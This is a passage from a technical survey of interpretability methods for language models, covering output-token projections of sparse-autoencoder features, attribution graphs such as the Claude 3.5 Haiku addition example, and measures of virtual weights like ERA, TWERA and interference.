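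Descriptions from top examples did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by 15% to 30%. Combining the evidence usually worked best on both tests. The exception was a set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where a more elaborate procedure for describing activating text scored highest on the input test. For Gemma-2, the combinations scored 6% to 10% above the best single method.

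The researchers also compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests: an input description from top examples and an output description from the vocabulary projection. The two agreed in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Even when both descriptions were good, one was often a poor substitute for the other, so a relational description should record them separately, as the bracket theory does when it distinguishes the input token ")" from the output token ")".

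Output tokens can help find inputs for a feature that seems to have none. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled dead features and built about 1,600 prompts for each, using the feature's output tokens and the descriptions based on those tokens. In residual stream SAEs, 62% of the sampled features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in MLP SAEs. Most successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token.

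With so many attempts per feature, some may succeed by chance. Gemma-2 also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which may make the tokens a feature promotes unusually likely to activate it.

A long list of output tokens often repeats one idea in many spellings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes an SAE, trained on the rows of the unembedding matrix, that breaks each token's vector into a few shared components. A researcher can then condense the list by explaining an output score with those components instead of separate tokens. But someone has to interpret the components, which loses part of the advantage of starting with tokens.

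### Training features to match tokens

Instead of looking for anchors after training, researchers can build them in. Zhang and colleagues did this with VASAE, a sparse autoencoder whose training pulls each feature toward the embedding of a token. For each decoder vector, they find the most similar embedding:

sᵢ = the largest value of cos(dᵢ, wₜ) over all tokens t

They then subtract the average of these similarities, multiplied by a small constant λ, from the usual reconstruction loss:

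loss = reconstruction error − λ · average of sᵢ

The second term is the anchor loss. Training lowers the total loss by reconstructing the activations more accurately and by moving decoder vectors closer to embeddings. A feature's nearest token can change during training, and the one that is nearest at the end becomes the feature's name.

The researchers counted a feature as aligned if its similarity to the nearest token was at least 0.8. In GPT-2, 89% to 94% of features were aligned in layers 0 to 10, and 68.5% in layer 11, the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% were aligned in the first layer, but alignment was lower in a middle layer and there was little in the final one, even though the researchers used a λ fifty times larger than for GPT-2.

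VASAE's training produces this alignment, so the results can't be evidence that GPT-2's own features are mostly about single tokens. In an ordinary SAE on GPT-2, the similarities were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and none reached 0.8. The VASAE results do show that dictionaries with token-like features can describe the same activations as well as ordinary ones. The reconstructions accounted for 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 with either kind of SAE, and 93.1% in Llama.

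These low similarities are compatible with the outliers that WeightLens detects. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the cosines between one direction and many randomly scattered vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a token with a cosine of only about 0.14 could be four standard deviations above average. An outlier token is by far the best match in the vocabulary, but it may account for very little of the feature's direction.

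Zhang and colleagues also tried making every decoder vector exactly equal to a token's embedding. The explained variance was then negative on average in both models, so the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation every time. Evidently the features must be able to differ somewhat from the embeddings.

Different features can also share a token name. In Llama's first layer, 119,016 aligned features shared 77,371 names. The researchers warn that the name is only a starting point, and that finding a feature's role requires evidence about when it is active, how it connects to other parts and what changes when someone intervenes on it. In Lewis's terms, the name is one old term in a definition that still lacks most of its relations.

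### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens relies on the assumption that a direction means the same thing in the middle of a model as at the end. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call this the main limitation of vocabulary projection. If later layers rotate or rescale the residual stream, a vector that seems to promote "food" at layer 5 may have a different effect on the output.

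The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for this by learning a separate transformation for each layer. A researcher trains a matrix A and an offset b so that the prediction from an early state matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, the tuned lens mostly shows very common tokens, while the logit lens mostly shows tokens outside the thousand most common. The logit lens probably shows these less common tokens because there are tens of thousands of them, so even a nearly arbitrary ranking would usually put one at the top. Its top tokens in early layers are therefore weak evidence about what a state represents.

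However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens strongly predicts where steering works, despite the mismatch. The two findings are compatible. If a direction lines up with the output tokens for a concept, adding more of it should affect the output predictably. The logit lens also produces a list of top tokens for directions that don't line up with any, but that list may mean little.

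In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the share of features with a tight cluster of output tokens rises with depth from almost nothing. Liu and Deng found the reverse for input tokens, whose clusters were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. A researcher who projected features only onto output tokens would wrongly conclude that the early features have nothing to do with particular tokens.

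The output projection also measures only a feature's direct effect on the next token. A feature in an early layer may influence the output mainly by activating later features, and its output scores don't include that influence.

### When one matrix does both jobs

GPT-2 and Gemma use a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. This saves memory, but the same matrix has to both represent input tokens and predict output tokens. Lopardo and colleagues found that prediction shapes the matrix more. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with tied weights and one without. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. In a comparison of two larger models, the corresponding similarities were 0.637 and 0.507.

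This seems to happen because the output side influences early training more than the input side does. In the first thousand steps of training a tied model, about 70% of the total size of the updates to the matrix came from the output side. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's updates by five, the matrix's similarity to the untied model's input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These changes were in the expected direction but small, and each setting had only one training run.

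The input projection is still valid in a tied model. The model starts from those embeddings, whatever shaped them, so their dot product with an encoder vector still measures a real connection. But the input and output projections are less independent, because they share the same token vectors. In Gemma-2, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors also tend to point in similar directions, so its input and output tokens will be similar almost automatically. Agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence about the feature than it would be in Llama.

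Tied weights also don't guarantee that a direction corresponds to the same token in the embedding and the unembedding. Suppose a model with two dimensions has the vector (1, 0) for token A and (2, 1) for token B. A feature that writes (1, 0) writes exactly the embedding of A, but its output score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so it promotes B more. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Rethinking Weight Tying* and propose training the two matrices so that unembedding reverses embedding. For existing models, a description has to specify whether each token was matched through the embedding or the unembedding.

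### Features that have no token of their own

All these methods work best when a feature depends on a particular word rather than on how words relate to each other. For example, one feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on references to things that the text has already mentioned or marks as definite. Words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter" contribute to its activation, but the word on which it is active could be almost anything, so no list of activating tokens would capture it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note a similar limit on the output side, where a feature that represents position in the text may have no natural expression in words.

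The same would be true of a feature that stays active on every word between "(" and ")". The word "apple" would activate it inside the brackets but not outside, so "apple" couldn't be an anchor. Other features could still connect it to tokens. For example, it might be activated by an earlier feature that detects "(", which does have an anchor. To find such a connection, researchers have to trace which features and earlier words contribute to the activation on particular inputs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this with CircuitLens, a companion method to WeightLens.

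## Tracing a feature's causal neighbors on a given input

An attribution graph can trace what causes a feature to activate on a single prompt, even if the feature isn't tied to a particular token. Later researchers have mostly adapted the version published by Ameisen and colleagues.

### Building the graph

The graph starts from a cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's MLP blocks. This replacement alone drifts away from the original model, because errors in one layer affect the next. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs in two ways:

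- They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization factors, and keep them fixed.
- At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Each of these differences becomes an error node in the graph.

The local replacement model matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly on the given prompt. It may compute them differently, though, so only an intervention on the original model can confirm a connection.

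Normally, a change in one feature can alter which earlier words the model attends to, as well as the information it takes from them. With the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The effect of a source s on a target t, which is an edge in the graph, is then

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. It combines the virtual weight with every route through attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each carry information between token positions. Unlike the virtual weight, these routes vary with the prompt. Token embeddings and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges are simply the strength of the connection.

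The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, which is its input before the threshold:

hₜ = Σ A(s→t)

Here is an invented feature with four incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Feature Q | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Token "(" | – | – | +0.9 |
| Error node | – | – | +0.3 |
| Preactivation | | | 1.8 |

If the feature's threshold is 1.6, the feature is active, with an activation of 1.8. Without feature P, the sum would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero. That is a drop of 1.8, although the edge from P is 1.2. An edge measures the source's contribution to the sum, which can differ from the effect of removing the source.

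These edges already give part of a relational description: on this prompt, P and "(" raise the feature, and Q lowers it.

### Pruning and supernodes

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that matter most to the output. They first convert each edge to a share by dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the example, that sum is 3.0, so the shares are 0.4 for P, 0.2 for Q, 0.3 for the token and 0.1 for the error node. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If the invented feature has a share of 0.5 in the output's score, the path from P through it to the output has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

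A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the shares in a matrix M, one calculation covers paths of every length:

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then prune the edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and published the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

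| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output, so it can remove a feature's main causes if that feature has little effect on the output. To describe a single feature, a researcher should therefore use one backward pass through the model to collect the feature's incoming edges before pruning.

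Even a pruned graph usually contains several features that do almost the same thing. When an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to different capitalizations and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues treat such a group as one supernode. They formed the groups by hand, after finding that clustering by decoder vectors or by connections could not produce every grouping they needed.

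A definition by role can handle split features by grouping them into a supernode. If one feature for "(" in prose and another for "(" in code both activate the bracket feature, x can stand for the pair. But the grouping applies only to the prompt being analyzed. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, the researchers grouped a feature with others for his name because of what it did on that prompt, even though it is more active on the word "synergy".

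### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest real example of a feature's role comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature was active. This showed them exactly what each feature responded to in these problems, so they didn't need to guess from text examples.

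The graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The features for sums that end in 5 and sums near 92 together activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs "95".

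Call the "6 + 9" feature x and the "sum ends in 5" feature y. The description of x is:

- Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 raise x.
- x raises y.
- x directly raises the scores of output numbers that end in 5.

The chain in this description starts from numbers in the prompt and ends at numbers in the output, so it is anchored to tokens at both ends. The description also distinguishes x from y, which has more causes. In the model's fixed weights, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "7 + 8" features as well as "6 + 9" features.

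Ameisen and colleagues had missed this difference when they labeled features from text examples alone. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because, in text where the sum is correct, a number ending in 5 follows either way. They also had trouble telling apart features that track the approximate size of a sum at different scales. They expect such mistakes to be worse on less orderly subjects, such as refusal, which has dozens of features for its different gradations.

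There is also a mathematical reason for a feature like x to exist. Suppose features for the individual numbers fed directly into a "sum is 5" feature. Its preactivation on a + b would be p(a) + q(b), where p(a) is the contribution of the left number and q(b) that of the right. To be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would need p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) each to exceed its threshold. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

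so at least one of the sums on the right would exceed the threshold too, and the feature would wrongly be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate numbers and a property of their sum. The "6 + 9" feature is part of that step.

The researchers also tested the paths in the original model. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" features weakened, but the "near 92" features mostly did not. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, though by the same reasoning (6 + 6) it should have been 92. These results are better evidence for separate paths than for this explanation of the exact answers.

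### Automating the reading

Reading one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. To save time, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini group the features. The model described each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph.

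They tested the method on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Earlier work had found that models answer such questions by first retrieving the state, so the graph for this prompt should contain a group for Texas even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two of the remaining graphs, and the third had no relevant features after pruning.

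It did much worse on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes were named for an arithmetic mechanism, and most of the rest were named for digits in the prompt or numbers in general. The groups still scored well on a standard test, in which a language model given a group's description and ten features picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time. Patel and colleagues concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group doesn't necessarily reveal how the model works.

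They used Gemma-2-2B, which may do addition differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But their method also ignored the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, so it had to infer roles mainly from text examples, the same kind of evidence that had misled human researchers about the "6 + 9" feature.

A feature's role can be clearer across several related prompts. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) had a language model write four or five variations on a prompt, recorded where each feature was most active, and used fixed rules to assign each feature a role. On the Dallas prompt, one layer-20 feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect the word "is". On the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as", and was most active on a "the" just before "capital", so they labeled it as promoting "capital".

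For the Dallas graph, the automatic method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human-labeled version had a completeness of 0.70 but used only 21 features. Adding features tends to raise completeness, so the higher score doesn't show that the automatic groups are better.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. The model then named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. The success rate on other subjects ranged from 18.9% for painters' first names to 77.8% for book authors. They tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair, so these are best-case rates, but the random features had a similar advantage.

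Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, made causes and effects the basis of the grouping. Their attribution profile for a feature consists of two lists for each prompt: how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation, and how much the feature contributed to each of the likeliest output tokens. The contributions include those that pass through other features, so every entry ends at a token. To compare two features on a prompt, they compute the cosine similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, c, replace negative values with zero, and combine them:

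similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.6, the result is 0.72. If c is zero or negative, the result is zero no matter how similar the inputs are. The method therefore tends to separate a feature that raises the score of ")" from one that lowers it, even if the same tokens activate both.

They applied this to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, again with questions about capitals. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict a group's profile. For input contributions, the average correlation was 0.77 using automatic labels and 0.78 using human ones. For output contributions, it was 0.81 and 0.65, respectively.

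A profile links input tokens directly to output tokens, so it omits the steps between them. On 36 + 59, the "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" features could have very similar profiles, since the same numbers activate both and both promote 95. Only "sum ends in 5" should be active on 37 + 58, but Arora and colleagues average the similarity only over prompts where both features appear, so this difference wouldn't count. The edge from one feature to the other would still distinguish them.

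### Grouping a feature's activations by cause

A feature can also have different causes on different inputs. CircuitLens looks for these by tracing many activations of the same feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly.
2. For each text, record the set of earlier features and attention heads that contributed unusually strongly. For a head, also record how far back the contributing token was.
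3. Drop contributors that appear in too few of the texts.
4. Compare the sets for every pair of texts, and put texts with similar sets in the same cluster.
5. Have a language model describe each cluster from the tokens that mattered, and then combine the descriptions.

The comparison uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

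J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Suppose one text has the contributors {p, q, r, s} and another has {p, q, r, t}. They share three of their five distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.6. A third text, with {p, u, v}, shares one of six with the first, so their similarity is about 0.17. The first two texts would be more likely to end up in the same cluster, even if they were about unrelated subjects.

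In Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Features in layer 0 mostly respond to particular tokens, so they usually have one kind of cause. A typical layer-7 feature has several, and its description should state the alternatives, such as "either P and Q together raise x, or R does", because a description that listed just one would be wrong about many of the feature's activations.

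The number of clusters depends on the method's settings. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that some clusters are parts of a larger mechanism, so 4.5 may overstate how many separate causes a layer-7 feature has. Layer 12 had the largest share of features whose activations formed no clusters.

CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effects on the next 15 tokens the model generates. One layer-21 feature is active on "on" and on certain verbs, but its role is hard to infer from these activations. It mainly makes the model generate phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Some of these words come several tokens later, so a projection onto the next token would miss them.

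### Why the model attended to a word

Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that features for the earlier "Sally" have edges to the output "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

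Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking down the attention scores. Before normalization, a head's score for attending from position m to an earlier position n is

score = xₘᵀ W xₙ

where xₘ and xₙ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Replacing each vector with its SAE reconstruction turns the score into a sum. Each pair of features, i at position m and j at position n, contributes

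fᵢ(xₘ) · fⱼ(xₙ) · dᵢᵀ W dⱼ

where the f's are the features' activations and the d's are their decoder vectors. There are also terms for the SAEs' constants and errors.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carried the information along each edge. The number of routes through these heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they used an SAE at every layer to make each edge cross only one attention block. However, effects through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so those effects may apply only to the prompt being studied.

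On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the right option because "correct answer" features were active on it.

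Each claim in the bracket theory relates two things, such as x and z, but attention requires claims that relate three. A feature at the current token and another at an earlier token together determine how much information moves between them, and this affects a third feature. Lewis's method allows such claims, because a postulate may contain relations among any number of things. But tokens also compete for attention, so a full explanation may have to cover why the model didn't attend to other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features responsible for that.

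### Suppressed features and unexplained errors

By default, an attribution graph contains only active features, so it tends to miss suppression. In the bracket theory, y switches z off. After a closing bracket, z is inactive, so the graph omits both z and the edge from y to z.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a prompt contains a familiar name. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model. Ordinary graphs omit inactive features. Researchers can add one, but they first need a reason to suspect that it matters, so a description built from ordinary graphs will probably contain too few negative relations.

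A feature's neighbors also depend on the type of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step path through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1. Its graph was easier to read but did not show a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains the same chain, the simpler graph describes the model less accurately.

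The error nodes limit how far back a researcher can trace any feature. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so a chain that reaches one stops there instead of continuing to an input token. In one attempted jailbreak, a user requested malware using scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

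Smaller errors can also determine whether a feature is active. In the invented example, P, Q and the token "(" together contribute 1.5, which is below the feature's threshold of 1.6. The feature is active only because the error node adds 0.3, so a description that listed only the other three sources would not explain why it was active. A relational description should therefore state how much of a feature's input came from errors.

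## Measuring connections that hold across inputs

An attribution graph describes how a feature worked on one prompt, but the feature may work differently on others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one input. On other inputs, a feature for English surnames might activate the same later feature, or the Polish feature might be active without activating the later one. Tracing more prompts would help but could not cover every input. Researchers can instead start from the virtual weights, which are the same on every prompt.

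### The virtual weight

The virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to a later feature j is the dot product of i's decoder vector and j's encoder vector, dᵢ · eⱼ. When i has activation aᵢ, it directly adds aᵢVᵢⱼ to the input of j at the same token.

Suppose feature i in a cross-layer transcoder writes (0.5, 0.2) at layer 3 and (0.1, 0.4) at layer 4, and feature j reads the direction (1, −0.5) at layer 5. The decoder vectors add up to (0.6, 0.6), so the virtual weight is 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Whenever i has an activation of 2, it directly adds 0.6 to the input of j.

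### Why unrelated features have virtual weights

A network with more features than dimensions can't give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But when five features share two dimensions, their directions can form a pentagon. Each feature then has a weight of about 0.31 to its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two, even though the features are unrelated.

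The overlaps are smaller in a real residual stream, but there are far more of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the squared cosine between two unrelated directions averages exactly 1/d in a d-dimensional stream. If a million unrelated features came before feature j, about 60 of them would have a cosine more than four times the typical size by chance. These 60 could easily outrank the few features that matter to j.

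Training may do little to remove such overlaps. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyzes a simplified sparse autoencoder and finds that training pushes two features' directions apart on examples where both are active, so it mainly separates features that are often active together. The derivation covers directions within one dictionary, but something similar probably applies to virtual weights. If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them never affects the loss, so training would not correct it.

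Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. Many of the features connected to it by its largest virtual weights were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked whether each was ever active together with the features it connected to, using about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of weights, a significant share of the positive ones linked features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together in text outside the sample, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

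In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found that the largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" in their one-layer model raises the score of the output token "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects it.

Large virtual weights can also be meaningful. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. Wang mapped the weights between attention heads in several models, and the strongest connections included known circuits for copying repeated text. Researchers therefore can't discard large weights as noise, and they need other evidence to decide which ones matter.

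### Averaging the effect over text

One source of evidence is how active the two features are together. On a single token, i contributes aᵢVᵢⱼ to the input of j. Averaging this over a large sample of text, and counting only tokens where j is active, gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · Vᵢⱼ

E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when j is active and 0 otherwise. If the two features are never active together, their ERA is zero no matter how large the virtual weight is.

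ERA treats a weak activation of j the same as a strong one, although weak activations are often less specific to the feature's main concept. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weighted each token by the activation of j, and divided by the average activation of j. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ · aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

The fraction, which we can call the co-activation factor, is a weighted average of the activation of i. The tokens on which j is most active count the most. Consider an invented sample of four tokens, with a virtual weight of 0.5:

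| Token | Activation of i | Activation of j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

For ERA, token 1 adds nothing to the sum, so the average is (1 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.75 and the ERA is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. For TWERA, the co-activation factor is (1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 4) / (0 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 1.5, so the TWERA is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If j were active on only one token in a million, its ERA with every source would be tiny, but its TWERA could still be large. ERA therefore measures how much a connection contributes across all text, while TWERA measures how much it contributes when j is active.

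Ranking the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA put many more interpretable ones near the top. A second "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed there, and many unrelated features dropped out.

### When TWERA promotes a tiny weight

TWERA can also reverse the order of the virtual weights, as in these three invented pairs of features:

| Pair | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | TWERA |
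|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |

Pair A has by far the largest weight, but its two features are never active together, so TWERA correctly removes it. Pair B has a moderate weight that the model regularly uses. Pair C ranks first, although its two directions barely overlap.

In pair C, the source's activation averages about 40 when the target is strongly active, so the source does add about 0.8 to the target's input. But if the source's activation is near 40 on almost every token, its co-activation factor is near 40 with every target, and it would score 0.8 with any target that had a virtual weight of 0.02 from it by chance. We would then learn almost nothing about that particular target from the high score. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, and concluded that the measure relies heavily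 on co-activation. A description should therefore list the virtual weight and the co-activation factor separately, so that readers can distinguish pair C from pair B.

### Restricting the features to one subject

A researcher can avoid most interference without rescaling by studying only features that are active on a narrow subject. For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, whose largest dictionary has 10 million. Most of the remaining connections made sense given which sums activated the two features they linked.

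This approach keeps the original virtual weights, so negative connections stay visible. It works best when researchers can list the inputs in advance, as they can for sums of two numbers. Some interference may remain, because two features can each be active on ten prompts but never on the same one. The results cover only the chosen subject, so they may miss important connections that a feature that helps with addition has in ordinary text.

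### Inhibition, attention and the choice of text

Co-activation is a poor measure of inhibition. If y in the bracket theory always switches z off, the two features are never active together, so their TWERA is zero, like that of pair A. A large negative weight between features that are never active together may be interference or very effective inhibition, and co-activation doesn't distinguish the two.

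Turner and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature similar input on both kinds of token, and the negative weights stop it from activating on the other whitespace. A description that listed only what raises the feature's activation would therefore omit what makes it specific to line breaks.

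ERA and TWERA also leave out information that attention heads carry from one position to another. Suppose x is active only on the token "(", while z is active on the words after it. They are never active on the same token, so their TWERA is zero even though x switches z on. Features that depend on context are especially likely to have connections of this kind. It is possible to calculate a separate fixed weight through each attention head:

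Vᵢⱼ(h) = dᵢ · (W_h eⱼ)

where W_h is a matrix for how head h carries information, written so that it translates the direction j reads into the direction the head would have to pick up. But how much this weight matters depends on where the head attends, which varies with the prompt.

The scores also depend on the sample of text. Suppose the source in pair B has an activation of 4 whenever the target is active in legal documents, and 0 whenever the target is active in code. If each kind of text accounts for half of the target's total activation, the co-activation factor is 2 and the TWERA is 0.6. If code accounts for 90% of it, the factor falls to 0.4 and the TWERA to 0.12, although the model is the same.

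Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid this dependence in WeightLens by using only virtual weights to select connections. But if the weights from a layer with 16,384 features followed a bell curve, about 22 would pass the cutoff by chance.

### Measuring what a connection does to the output

A more direct test is to remove a connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah and colleagues used this test to define interference weights as those that don't reduce the loss. In a version of their toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. They also trained pairs of networks from different random starts. In their simpler model, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that recurs in a separately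 trained model is therefore more likely to be real.

Turner and colleagues applied the test to a trained language model. They call the increase in loss after removing a weight its helpfulness. Because this is expensive to calculate, they also used a cheaper measure called Fisher effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the score of an output token with probability p, it is

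effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the token is very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00005. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, over 500 times as much. For the same reason, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but ranks low, with about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN".

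For a connection into another feature, they recalculate that feature's activation without the connection, which also captures inhibition. Suppose z has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4, including −1.2 from y. Without y, the input would be 1.6 and z would be active. The connection therefore gets credit for keeping z off, whereas its TWERA would be zero.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But 47.6% of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, and the one-layer model has about 331 million virtual weights, which leaves far too many helpful ones to read individually. Effectiveness also didn't separate helpful from harmful weights in the middle of the ranking. Turner and colleagues describe effectiveness as an improvement on ERA and TWERA, but found the measures quite similar. They don't expect the new measures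 to scale well to the largest models, where approximations such as TWERA may still be needed.

Another approach is to train a dictionary to have few connections. In *Sparsely Connected Cross Layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) used training to learn which virtual weights to keep and set the rest to zero. The remaining weights can be negative, and some pass through attention heads. In a six-layer model with about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable. But many features were dead, and Drori doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary. Memory use grows with the square of the dictionary's size, which makes the method hard to apply to large models.

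### Choosing a measure

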